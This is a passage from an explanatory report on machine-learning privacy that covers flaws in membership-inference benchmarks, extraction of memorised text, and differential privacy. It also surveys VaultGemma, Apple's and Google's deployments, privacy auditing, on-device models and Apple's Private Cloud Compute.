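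*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) exposed the error with "blind" attacks that don't use the model at all. In WikiMIA, a widely used test, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best published attack found 43.2% of the members. Checking the dates mentioned in each article found 52.3%, and a program that used only which words appeared found 94.7%. Blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight test collections in the paper.

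Matching the dates more closely may not remove the problem. One collection compared scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a label used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

An assessor can check for this error in two ways:

- Train a simple classifier on the words of some members and non-members, without using the model, and test it on the rest. An AUC well above 0.5 means that the groups differ for reasons unrelated to training.
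- Run the attack on a second model that trained on none of the records. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this check, and counts as a leak only the accuracy above what the attack achieves on the second model.

Avoiding the error from the start is better. If a model's developers shuffled its training data, a tester can take a copy saved partway through training and compare texts already used to train it with texts used later. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Its blind checks scored close to 0.5, but so did all six attacks it tested, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

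*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The word check then had an AUC of 0.50, equivalent to chance, while the best attacks averaged 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed some attacks' AUC by as much as 0.42. Even 0.68 may overstate the attacks' success, because groups with similar words can still differ in how predictable their text is. When another team also matched documents by difficulty, attacks without a reference model scored between 0.52 and 0.57. A word-check score near 0.50 is therefore necessary but does not prove that a test is sound.

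### One document or many

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the coin game in a real training run. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developers have published its training data and the order in which it was used. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, flipped a coin to choose one document from each pair, and inserted the chosen documents into a late stage of training. For comparison they used the developers' own version of the model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions and is a better reference than any real attacker would have.

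For documents that were new to the model and used only once in training, the AUC was 0.767. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the basic attack found only 3.8% of the members, and an improved version found 8.8%. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the basic attack would be false alarms. Imperfect reference models therefore do not fully explain Hayes and colleagues' modest results.

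Some kinds of document were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic attack found 52% of the posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Training on a post raised its score by about as much as training on a paper did, but scores for papers varied more for other reasons.

Combining evidence from several documents also makes detection easier. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set. For the same chance, an attacker who retrained the model from its published recipe would need 14 pairs, and one who had only a public copy from before the late stage would need 87. Someone with dozens of posts in the training data may therefore be more exposed than the results for single documents suggest.

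A test on a collection can fail badly if the comparison documents come from a different source. When researchers compared sets of 13 scientific papers that were not in the model's training data with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Training on similar papers had improved the model's performance on all papers of that kind. Similarly, a patient's letters might seem to be in a hospital's training data because the model was trained on other patients' letters.

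### Why small, repeated and fine-tuned data are more exposed

Each record in a small dataset has more influence on the model, and developers often make several passes over the data to train the model enough. Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of repetition separately from the total amount of training. One pass over a full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while two passes over half of it gave 0.744. In another test, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

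When a model trains on each text only once, a smaller dataset is not always more exposed. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 with both 50,000 and 10 million. A model trained once on very few texts may not learn enough to reveal that any of them were in its training data.

Copies of a document in the training data make it easier to detect, as repeated passes do. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers once, twice, four times and eight times, the share they could detect at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% to 14%, 41% and 79%. These figures are rough, because the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs each. A hospital should still remove duplicates before training, since a discharge letter may be in several files.

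Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, specialised collection, such as a clinic's notes. It often makes several passes over a small dataset, and little training follows to overwrite what the model has learned. In Banaei and colleagues' study, documents inserted early kept at most about a fifth of their initial effect by the end of that training stage, while the latest ones kept about four fifths. However, the early documents had a larger effect at first, so both groups were about equally detectable at the end. The further training that turned the model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect intact, so developers cannot rely on that step to hide earlier data.

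Tests on fine-tuned models can also contain the error that Das and colleagues found. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports large improvements from an attack that changes a fine-tuned model slightly and measures how the model responds to a question and answer. The non-members in its tests were questions about later events and questions paired with false answers. The attack may partly be detecting falsehood, because a model may respond differently to a false answer even if it never trained on the true one.

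### Evidence on health, viewing and location data

For health data, Homer and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that published statistics can reveal that someone took part in a study, though the attacker must already have the person's genetic profile. The Texas hospital test is closer to the case of a hospital putting a prediction model online. It found a real leak, but the model was badly overfitted and half of the records tested came from its training data. A hospital should repeat the test on its own model, using LiRA and a realistic share of training records.

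Some hospitals instead release synthetic records, generated by a model trained on real patients' records. An attacker can train generators with and without a person's record and compare what they produce. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso found that synthetic data either failed to prevent such attacks or lost much of its usefulness, so synthetic records still need testing.

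A clinic's chatbot may also search a database of records while it answers. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested attacks on such systems. In one, the attacker enters part of a document and checks how closely the reply matches the rest. A close match suggests that the document is in the database, even if the model never trained on it. An assessor should therefore test the database separately from the model.

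Recommendation systems can reveal what individuals have bought or watched because they learn from those choices. In *"You Might Also Like"* (2011), Calandrino and colleagues monitored public lists of similar items on shopping and music sites. If a new item rose in several lists linked to things a customer was known to own, they could infer that the customer had probably just acquired it. *RecPS* (2025) adapts the less computationally demanding version of LiRA to score privacy risk in recommendation systems, which could help a streaming service find its most exposed users. People with unusual tastes are probably most at risk, for the same reason that obscure films identified Netflix subscribers.

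The Bangkok check-ins show that a model of people's movements can reveal whose data it was trained on. Aggregate counts, such as the number of phones in each district every hour, are more like the genetic totals. A commuter adds one to a particular sequence of counts, and an attacker who knows her routine can check whether those counts are slightly higher than expected. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro demonstrated such attacks in *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2018). Their success depended on what the attacker already knew, the number of people counted and the period covered. An assessor should pay most attention to long series of counts for small groups, where one person's routine makes the most difference.

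### Memorised text

Extraction goes further than membership inference because the attacker recovers the training data itself, instead of checking whether a record they already have was in it. The attacker may give the model the first words of a private letter and get it to produce the rest. This works only if the model has memorised the text closely enough to reproduce it.

A model can reveal that it trained on a text even when it is unlikely to recite it, so a low extraction rate does not show that attackers can't tell who was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues gave a model the first 50 tokens of the 1,000 texts that LiRA had ranked as most likely to be in its training data, and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. LiRA was right about 713 of the texts. Even for the most extractable of these, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.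 However, the model was small and had trained on its data only once, and Makhlouf and colleagues found that extraction increases with model size and with how often personal details appear in the training data.

Text that looks like a leak from the training data may be inferred or made up. A model that names someone's home town may have memorised it or worked it out from clues in the conversation (attribute inference). It can also generate a plausible but false email address or phone number. For this reason, when Makhlouf and colleagues tested models trained on emails from the energy company Enron, they counted an address or number as verified only if it appeared in both the original emails and the training data. Removing a record from the training data can prevent a model from reciting it, but the model may still infer the same fact from what the person writes.

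## Training models and publishing statistics with differential privacy

Differential privacy counters membership inference by limiting how much one person's record can change a published table or a trained model. An organisation meets the limit by adding random noise to people's answers or to what it calculates from them. The limit holds against every attack on the result, including future ones, but how much it protects depends on several settings.

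### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask embarrassing questions without learning anyone's true answer. In a common version, a researcher asks employees whether they have ever had treatment for depression. Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

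An employee who has had treatment says "yes" 75% of the time, 50% from telling the truth and 25% from the second coin. One who hasn't says "yes" 25% of the time. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from someone who has had treatment, and a "no" three times as likely from someone who hasn't. The privacy budget ε is the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln 3, or about 1.1. *Differential Privacy Fundamentals* (2021), which uses the same probabilities, describes the protection as a sort of plausible deniability.

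The researcher can still estimate how many employees have had treatment. If *p* is the true share:

share answering "yes" = 0.25 + 0.5 × *p*

If 40% answer "yes", *p* is 30%.

A manager who sees the answers learns a little about each person. A "yes" raises the probability that a particular employee has had treatment from 30% to 56%. Because of the noise, the researcher would need about four and a half times as many employees to match the precision of a survey in which everyone told the truth, but people often lie when asked such a question directly.

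### The definition

A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

- *M* is the procedure that turns private data into a result, such as a table or a trained model. It includes random noise, so it can give different results from the same data.
- *D* and *D′* are "neighbouring" datasets, which differ only in one person's data. One might contain Maria's record and the other not.
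- *S* is any set of possible results, such as "the published count is above 200". Pr is the probability of getting a result in that set, and it comes only from the noise in *M*.
- e^ε is the largest factor by which one person's data can change that probability. If ε is 0, nobody's data can affect the result, which makes the result useless.
- δ is a small allowance for cases that break the e^ε limit. Randomised response needs no such allowance, so its δ is 0.

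The inequality must hold for every possible *S* and every pair of neighbouring datasets, in either order, so it covers unusual patients as well as typical ones. It also holds whatever else the attacker knows. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, point out that with this guarantee, public film reviews would help an attacker no more against a subscriber who is in Netflix's data than against one who is not.

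Publishing only totals is not enough to protect privacy. An attacker could ask Maria's addiction clinic how many patients came because of alcohol, and then how many patients other than Maria did. If the answers are 212 and 211, the attacker knows that Maria went because of alcohol, even though both totals cover hundreds of people.

One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the clinic can protect the count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with a spread of 1 ÷ ε. The noise stays within about 3 of zero 95% of the time when ε is 1, and within about 30 when ε is 0.1. The noise does not depend on the size of the count, so at ε of 0.1 a national total of 20,000 would lose little accuracy, while a count of 20 would be useless.

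### Training a model with noise

Training adjusts a model's parameters many times. For each training example, software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and uses the average to adjust the parameters. An unusual patient's record can produce a very large gradient and detectably affect the model.

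The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits that mark:

1. Sample: the software picks a random batch, giving each example the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute: it calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip: it shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit *C*. With *C* at 1, a gradient of length 0.8 stays as it is and one of length 12 shrinks to 1.
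4. Add noise: it adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C*. It then divides by the expected batch size and updates the model.
5. Account: it adds this step's privacy loss to a running total, and training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

With *B* for the expected batch size, *gᵢ* for the gradient of example *i*, and σ for the noise setting, the update in steps 3 and 4 is:

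update = (1 ÷ *B*) × (sum of *gᵢ* × min(1, *C* ÷ length of *gᵢ*) + noise with standard deviation σ*C*)

Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Both steps are needed because noise of a fixed size could not hide a gradient of unlimited length.

Clipping affects unusual patients most, because their records tend to produce the largest gradients. A model may therefore be less accurate for people with rare diseases. Gary Howarth, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise.

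*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also objects that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who holds the model's parameters, while many companies let outsiders see only the model's answers. These companies may give up accuracy to stop an attack that their customers cannot carry out. The objection is reasonable for a hospital that keeps its model on its own server, provided that nobody steals the model, but it does not apply if the hospital publishes the model for download.

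### Choosing the settings

An organisation first has to decide whether to protect one record or one person. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft written for NIST, consider this choice in many ways more important than ε. A guarantee for single taxi trips hides each journey, but the published results can still reveal where a regular passenger lives. If a hospital protects each visit at an ε of 0.5, a patient with 40 visits is guaranteed only the much weaker protection of an ε of 20 for all her visits together.

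A hospital can protect each patient, rather than each visit, by using at most, say, ten visits per patient and adding enough noise to hide all ten. With free text, it can be hard to decide whose data it is, because one person's email may describe another person's illness.

The organisation must also decide where to add the noise. In the central model, a trusted body holds the true data and adds noise to its results. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, as in randomised response, so the collector never receives the true answers. The local model needs far more noise. If a million people answer a yes-or-no question at ε of 1.1, the noise typically shifts the estimated number of "yes" answers by about 870 people in the local model and by about one in the central model. But the central model does not protect people from the body that holds the data, or from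 anyone who breaks into its servers.

Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments use values between 1 and 20, and experiments show that the higher ones do not always protect people in practice. How to choose ε remains an open question.

The value of δ must be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise, a procedure could pick one patient at random, publish her whole record and still satisfy the definition. The reported ε also depends on δ. Near and Darais describe one guarantee that an organisation could report as either ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. An assessor should compare the ε of two guarantees only if they have the same δ and protect the same unit.

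Every release from the same data uses up some of the budget. Ten tables at ε of 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1, while a weekly table at 0.5 reaches 26 in a year. The total matters because each answer has fresh noise, and an attacker can average several answers to cancel it out. More careful accounting gives a lower total when there are many releases, but the total still rises. If two departments each use a budget of 1 on the same patients, the patients' combined limit is 2, even if neither department knows about the other. Once the budget is used up, the organisation has to refuse further questions. The guarantee doesn't cover any exact figures it publishes from the same data.

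### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership attacks. Suppose an attacker says "member" whenever the result falls in some set *S*. If Maria's record is in the data, the probability of that verdict is the attack's true positive rate. If it is not, the probability is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

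*That which we call private* (2019) states the same limit. Swapping *D* and *D′* gives a second one, which matters when ε is large:

true positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false positive rate − δ) ÷ e^ε

The table takes the lower of the two and treats δ as negligible.

| ε | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
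| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An attacker can do little better than guess when ε is 1, but the guarantee rules out almost nothing by the time ε reaches 8. The LiRA attack identified 8.4% of an image classifier's training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is more than the guarantee would allow for any ε below about 4.4.

The limit also applies to an attacker's confidence about one person. When δ = 0, the result can multiply the odds he gives to Maria having been a patient by at most e^ε. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance could become at most 73% sure at ε = 1. If he started at 1%, he could reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 97% at ε = 8.

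These are worst cases, in which the attacker knows every other record and, with DP-SGD, sees the model after every training step. Most attackers see only the finished model, so a model trained at ε of 8 may resist every known attack. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes research that links privacy budgets to the success rates of actual attacks, which helps an organisation estimate its current risk, but a better attack could change the estimate. A hospital that uses ε of 8 is relying mainly on the results of such attacks, so it should attack its own model as thoroughly as if it had no guarantee.

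### VaultGemma

The best-documented private language model is VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025. Google used DP-SGD for all of the model's initial training. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee does not cover the model's vocabulary of word fragments, which Google took from earlier models.

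Google trained the model for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. It added noise to each parameter's total with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. That is less than the most one sequence could contribute, so the privacy also depends on random sampling. Each sequence probably entered only about four batches on average, judging by the 13 trillion tokens of training text, and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

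The next table compares VaultGemma's scores on four standard tests with those of Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), both trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
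| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare the model's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous for HellaSwag, on which GPT-2 did clearly better. The gap with Gemma 3, however, overstates how much privacy protection reduces performance, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training method.

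The largest loss was on general knowledge, which fits how the guarantee works. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can usually supply one that appears in many. This applies to public facts, such as the details of an obscure battle, as well as private ones, such as a patient's diagnosis.

Google tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It found no memorised text, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. But Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that such a random sample consists mostly of text that appears only once, which models seldom memorise anyway.

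One test used about 14,500 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

This result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which covers each copy of a sequence separately. Five copies have a combined ε of about 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the guarantee hardly limits what the model can reveal about them. Google's data preparation could include a document up to seven times, besides any copies already on the web. A person whose address appears on twenty pages therefore gets little protection from an ε of 2 per sequence. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together where developers know which data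 belong to whom.

Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts that combined a common first name with a request for contact details. Two of the answers matched real people. That is weak evidence of memorisation, because the researchers could not check the training data and a model can sometimes guess a plausible work address.

Few organisations could copy Google's approach, which used 2,048 specialised processors. Private training works with very large batches because they spread the same noise over more examples. A clinic with 400 patients has too little data for such batches. Near and Darais conclude that private training works best for simple models and very large datasets, so the clinic would do better with a simple risk formula or a few noisy tables.

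A hospital with more data could fine-tune an existing language model with differential privacy. Work since VaultGemma has taken this approach. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to a model that completes programmers' code, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's tools for tuning and testing such models. However, private fine-tuning protects only the hospital's own records. The original model may already have memorised a patient's forum posts, and the VaultGemma report warns that calling the result private can create "a false sense of security".

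### Statistics from phones

Apple and Google have used differential privacy on data from many millions of phones. Apple uses the local model to learn, for example, which emoji people type and which kinds of data they edit in its Health app. Its published settings allow one submission a day for each of these. Google used the central model for its COVID-19 mobility reports, which showed how visits to places such as shops and workplaces changed during the pandemic. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes the method.

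| Release | What the guarantee covers | ε | Main cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2 | General knowledge far below that of ordinary models |
| Apple's emoji counts | One person's submission for one day | 4 | Useful only for the most popular emoji |
| Apple's Health data types | One person's submission for one day | 2 | Rarely edited types are hard to count |
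| Google's mobility reports | One person's movements for one day | 2.64 | No figures for areas with too few users |

The ε values of these releases aren't directly comparable because they protect different things. Apple's and Google's limits also reset each day. Over a fortnight, Google's mobility reports could use up a combined ε of about 37 for one person, which provides almost no mathematical guarantee. A daily limit therefore hides one clinic visit much better than it hides treatment every weekday for a month.

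The mobility reports were probably much safer than that number suggests. One commuter adds 1 to a count for a whole county, and Google withheld figures when the noisy number of users was below 100. The size of those groups provides most of the protection against someone trying to detect a person's routine, so another company could not safely use the same ε for hourly counts on a single street.

The Health app figures reveal less about illness than their name implies, because Apple collects which types of data a person edits, not the readings. Still, someone who edits a blood glucose record every day is more likely than most to have diabetes. An ε of 2 hides this fairly well in one day's submission, but a month's submissions could reveal it if Apple linked them under one identifier. Apple says it removes identifiers, but differential privacy does not enforce this, so users have to trust Apple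 to do it.

For *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined Apple's software. They found that each piece of data had an ε of only 1 or 2, but that four features together could use up to 16, and this allowance renewed every day. Apple has since published its settings, so outsiders no longer have to work them out from the software.

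### What a study reveals about a smoker

Differential privacy leaves a population's general patterns in place, and people can still apply them to an individual. Dwork and Roth give the example of a man who smokes. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and his insurer, which knows that he smokes, raises his premiums. The study may also persuade him to quit.

If the study used differential privacy, it would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without him, and his premiums would have risen even if he had refused to take part. Dwork and Roth therefore hold that the study did not leak his information. In their draft, Near and Darais warn readers that differential privacy does not stop anyone from making inferences about them.

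This is why the method does not prevent most of the attribute inference described earlier. A supermarket could train a model with ε = 0.1 to predict diabetes from purchases. The training would hide whether any customer's record was in the data, but the model could still infer from a woman's receipts that she is diabetic. An LLM trained with differential privacy could likewise infer a forum user's age or city, because it needs only general knowledge and the user's own posts.

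Lowering ε further would add noise, but enough noise to prevent the intrusive inference would also ruin the supermarket's useful prediction, because the two are the same output. To protect the woman, someone has to keep her receipts away from the model or restrict what the supermarket does with the prediction.

Differential privacy prevents attribute inference that depends on the person's own record. If only one patient in a clinic's data has a certain rare disease, a table published at a low ε will not reveal her diagnosis to a neighbour who knows everything else about her. But protecting each person's record separately can be insufficient when relatives take part. A woman's genetic risk may be clear from the data of her mother and three sisters, and a guarantee that covers one person at a time is weaker for the four of them together, at four times the ε.

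### Faulty code

The mathematics can be right and the software wrong. Near and Darais list several ways this happens:

- A table shows only categories that contain someone. If a row for a rare drug appears only when a patient has used it, the row itself reveals her. The clinic should fix the list of drugs beforehand and add noise to the zeros too.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision. When software adds a small amount of noise to a very large number, rounding can remove the noise.
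- An outsider who may write his own queries could write one that runs slowly, or stops with an error, only if Maria is in the data. He then learns the answer without looking at the noisy result.

In private training, some versions of DP-SGD introduce another source of error by dividing the summed gradients by the actual number of examples in a batch instead of the expected number. Including Maria's data then slightly changes the weight of every other example, so the usual privacy calculation may not apply. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats this version separately in its corrected privacy analysis.

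Near and Darais advise organisations to use well-tested software instead of writing their own. One option is JAX-Privacy, which Google used for VaultGemma. According to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, the library includes tools for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing. No library can protect the original data, so someone who steals the patient records can read the details that the noise in the tables was meant to hide.

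### Auditing a claim

NIST published its final guidelines in March 2025 to help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody could ever be re-identified. If a vendor says it uses differential privacy, an assessor should ask for ε, δ, the unit of protection, the party that holds the true data, and the total budget for all releases, because the claim alone specifies none of these. Even complete answers describe only what the software is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does.

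To test what the software actually does, an auditor can attack it and use the limit on membership inference in reverse:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate)

Suppose a vendor claims an ε of 1. The auditor trains 1,000 models with a test record and 1,000 without it, and an attack flags 50 of the first group and 2 of the second. The ratio is 25, which suggests an ε of at least 3.2. Chance could account for part of this because 2 is a small count, but even with a cautious allowance for that at 95% confidence, ε must be at least about 1.6, so the claim is false.

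In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited published code for a private image classifier with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed that the true value was above 2.79.

An audit can disprove a privacy claim but not prove it, because a weak attack may miss a serious leak. Training thousands of copies of a large language model for an audit is also impractical. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski instead insert a random selection of many test records into a single training run, then guess which ones were included. This takes much less computation but usually gives a looser estimate of ε.

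The records an auditor inserts have to match the unit that needs protection. If a hospital wants to protect whole patients, its auditor should insert every letter and test result of an invented patient, including the duplicates that real files contain. An audit that inserts one letter at a time could pass a model that reveals anyone with a long medical history.

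## Keeping data on the device or hidden from the server

Differential privacy limits what a published table or trained model reveals about one person, but the company that runs the model still receives that person's chats, receipts or sensor readings. Other techniques keep some or all of this material from the company. Some keep it on the owner's device. Others send a server the question without the background information, process everything for a few seconds on a sealed server, or give the server only totals or encrypted numbers.

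### Running the model on the device

If a phone runs the model itself, the data never has to leave the device. Phones can already run small models. Apple's on-device model had about three billion parameters in 2025, according to *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025). Google's Pixel 11 phones run the latest version of Gemini Nano, as Boone and Rathi (2026) announced in *The Pixel 11 series*.

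Devices that run small models still send many tasks to a server. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) checked which of Apple's AI features ran locally on a Mac with macOS 15.4. Proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran locally, but summarising a text and suggesting a reply to an email did not. The system switched between local and server models without notifying the user, and it had no setting to allow only local models.

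Running everything locally lowers the quality of the answers. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) compared two models on questions that called for a personal answer. A 3-billion-parameter model with access to the user's past questions scored 0.395 out of 1, while a 14-billion-parameter model with no background on the user scored 0.424.

Sensor data strains a phone further, because a few seconds of readings can fill a small model's memory. Written out as text, each reading takes up three tokens. *PocketTSLM* (Rosenblattl, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) instead condenses every four readings into one item that the language model can process alongside words, which cuts the length by a factor of 12. A ten-second recording of heart activity from 12 leads shrinks from 36,000 tokens to 3,000, which the phone can handle. The researchers ran the system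 on an iPhone Air with a language model of about a billion parameters.

| Task | Wait for the first word | Peak memory | Accuracy on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the sleep stage from 30 seconds of brain activity (EEG) | 3.0 seconds | 3.8 GiB | 17 of 20 |
| Answering a question about 10 seconds of heart activity (ECG) | 11.6 seconds | 4.2 GiB | Not reported |

With only 20 clips, the sleep result has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The original version of the model scored 81% on the full test set, so running it on the phone probably reduces accuracy little or not at all. But the clips came from public research collections, and recording brain activity requires electrodes on the head. The test shows that a phone can run such a model, but not how accurate the model would be with data from an ordinary watch.

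The demonstration app makes no network connections while the model runs. Another app could use the same model to infer that the user has a sleep disorder and send that inference to an advertiser. The inference takes only a few bytes, so it is easier to send unnoticed than a night of recordings. Televisions with ACR already send fingerprints of what is on the screen in a similar way. Rosenblattl and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's legal duties still depend on what the app logs and exports. An assessor can switch on airplane mode to see whether a feature works offline, but should also monitor traffic after reconnecting, because an app can store its inferences and send them later.

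Data stored on the device can still be stolen. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that took frequent screenshots and analysed them on the PC. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont showed that Recall kept the text extracted from these screenshots in an unencrypted database, which malware could copy in seconds. Microsoft postponed the release, encrypted the database and made the feature optional.

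### Splitting the work with a server

Salemi and Zamani designed a method called P³ that uses a server's stronger model but keeps the user's profile on the user's own device:

1. The device sends the question to the server, without the profile.
2. The server's model drafts the next ten tokens of the answer.
3. A small model on the device, which can consult the profile, checks each token in turn. It accepts the token if *P*(drafted token) ÷ *P*(its own favourite token) is at least 0.05.
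4. At the first token that fails, the device substitutes its favourite and discards the rest of the draft. It then returns the text so far, with a placeholder for any phone number, email address or similar identifier from the profile.
5. The server continues from there, and the two repeat the process until the answer is complete.

In one example, a student asks how to cope with failing academically. The server suggests "staying positive", and the device changes this to "staying organized" because the student's profile mentions a heavy course load. If the small model gave "positive" a probability of 2% and "organized" 60%, the ratio would be 0.033, so the device would make the change.

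P³ scored 0.462, compared with 0.492 when the server received the relevant parts of the profile. To measure leakage, the researchers gave another LLM the question and the finished answer. It had to pick either the user's profile from five profiles or the right value of an attribute, such as occupation or religion, from five options.

| What the attacker had | Right profile | Right attribute |
|---|---|---|
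| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| The question and an answer written without the profile | 22.5% | 55% |
| The question and the P³ answer | 24% | 58.5% |

Each test used 200 cases, so with P³ the attacker got only three more profiles and seven more attributes right. Differences that small could be due to chance, or the true leak could be somewhat larger. The attacker learned far more from the question itself, and rewording it made little difference. The 22.5% figure understates the risk from the question, because the researchers deliberately chose four wrong profiles that resembled the right one. When the wrong profiles were chosen at random, the attacker picked the right one nearly every time from the question alone.

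A real provider would also know which of its drafted words the device had rejected, and could collect such clues over many conversations. The tests included neither advantage.

An answer took 23.6 seconds on average, with both models running on data-centre processors. A phone would be slower. No major chatbot offers this method. Salemi and Zamani could not test it with GPT or Gemini because those services do not let a user edit a half-written answer and have the model continue from there.

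### One request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A trusted execution environment lets a server process the whole profile while hiding it from the company that runs the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists three protections: the processor encrypts the server's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a statement of which software it has loaded. A remote user can check this statement, called an attestation, before sending any data.

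Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that Apple announced in 2024 and built on its own chips with the same aims. Suppose a woman asks her iPhone to summarise an email from her oncologist, and the phone needs a server to do it:

1. **Getting permission.** The phone has already proved to Apple that it may use the service and received a credential. Apple signs this credential "blind", as if signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. It can later recognise its own signature but cannot tell whose credential it is. The phone exchanges the credential for a batch of one-time tokens.
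2. **Choosing servers.** Apple's system proposes a few servers without knowing who is asking. An intruder who controls one server therefore cannot steer this woman's requests to it.
3. **Checking the software.** Each server supplies an attestation with a fingerprint of its software, a short code calculated from the programs it runs. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of releases. If it finds no match, it sends nothing.
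4. **Sending the email.** The phone encrypts the email so that only the servers that passed can read it. It sends the request through another company's relay, which sees the phone's internet address but not the email. Apple receives the request without the address.
5. **Answering.** A gateway checks the one-time token. A server decrypts the email, writes the summary, returns it and deletes the data.

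The third step makes secret changes difficult. If Apple added a line of code that saved emails, the fingerprint would change, and phones would not use the server until the altered release appeared in the log. Apple promises to publish the programs for each log entry so that researchers can inspect them.

The server still processes the email unencrypted, so the woman depends on its software to delete it. An attestation proves which software is running, but not that it is free of faults. Dittmar and colleagues add that Apple publishes only part of the source code, and that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from it to check that the two match.

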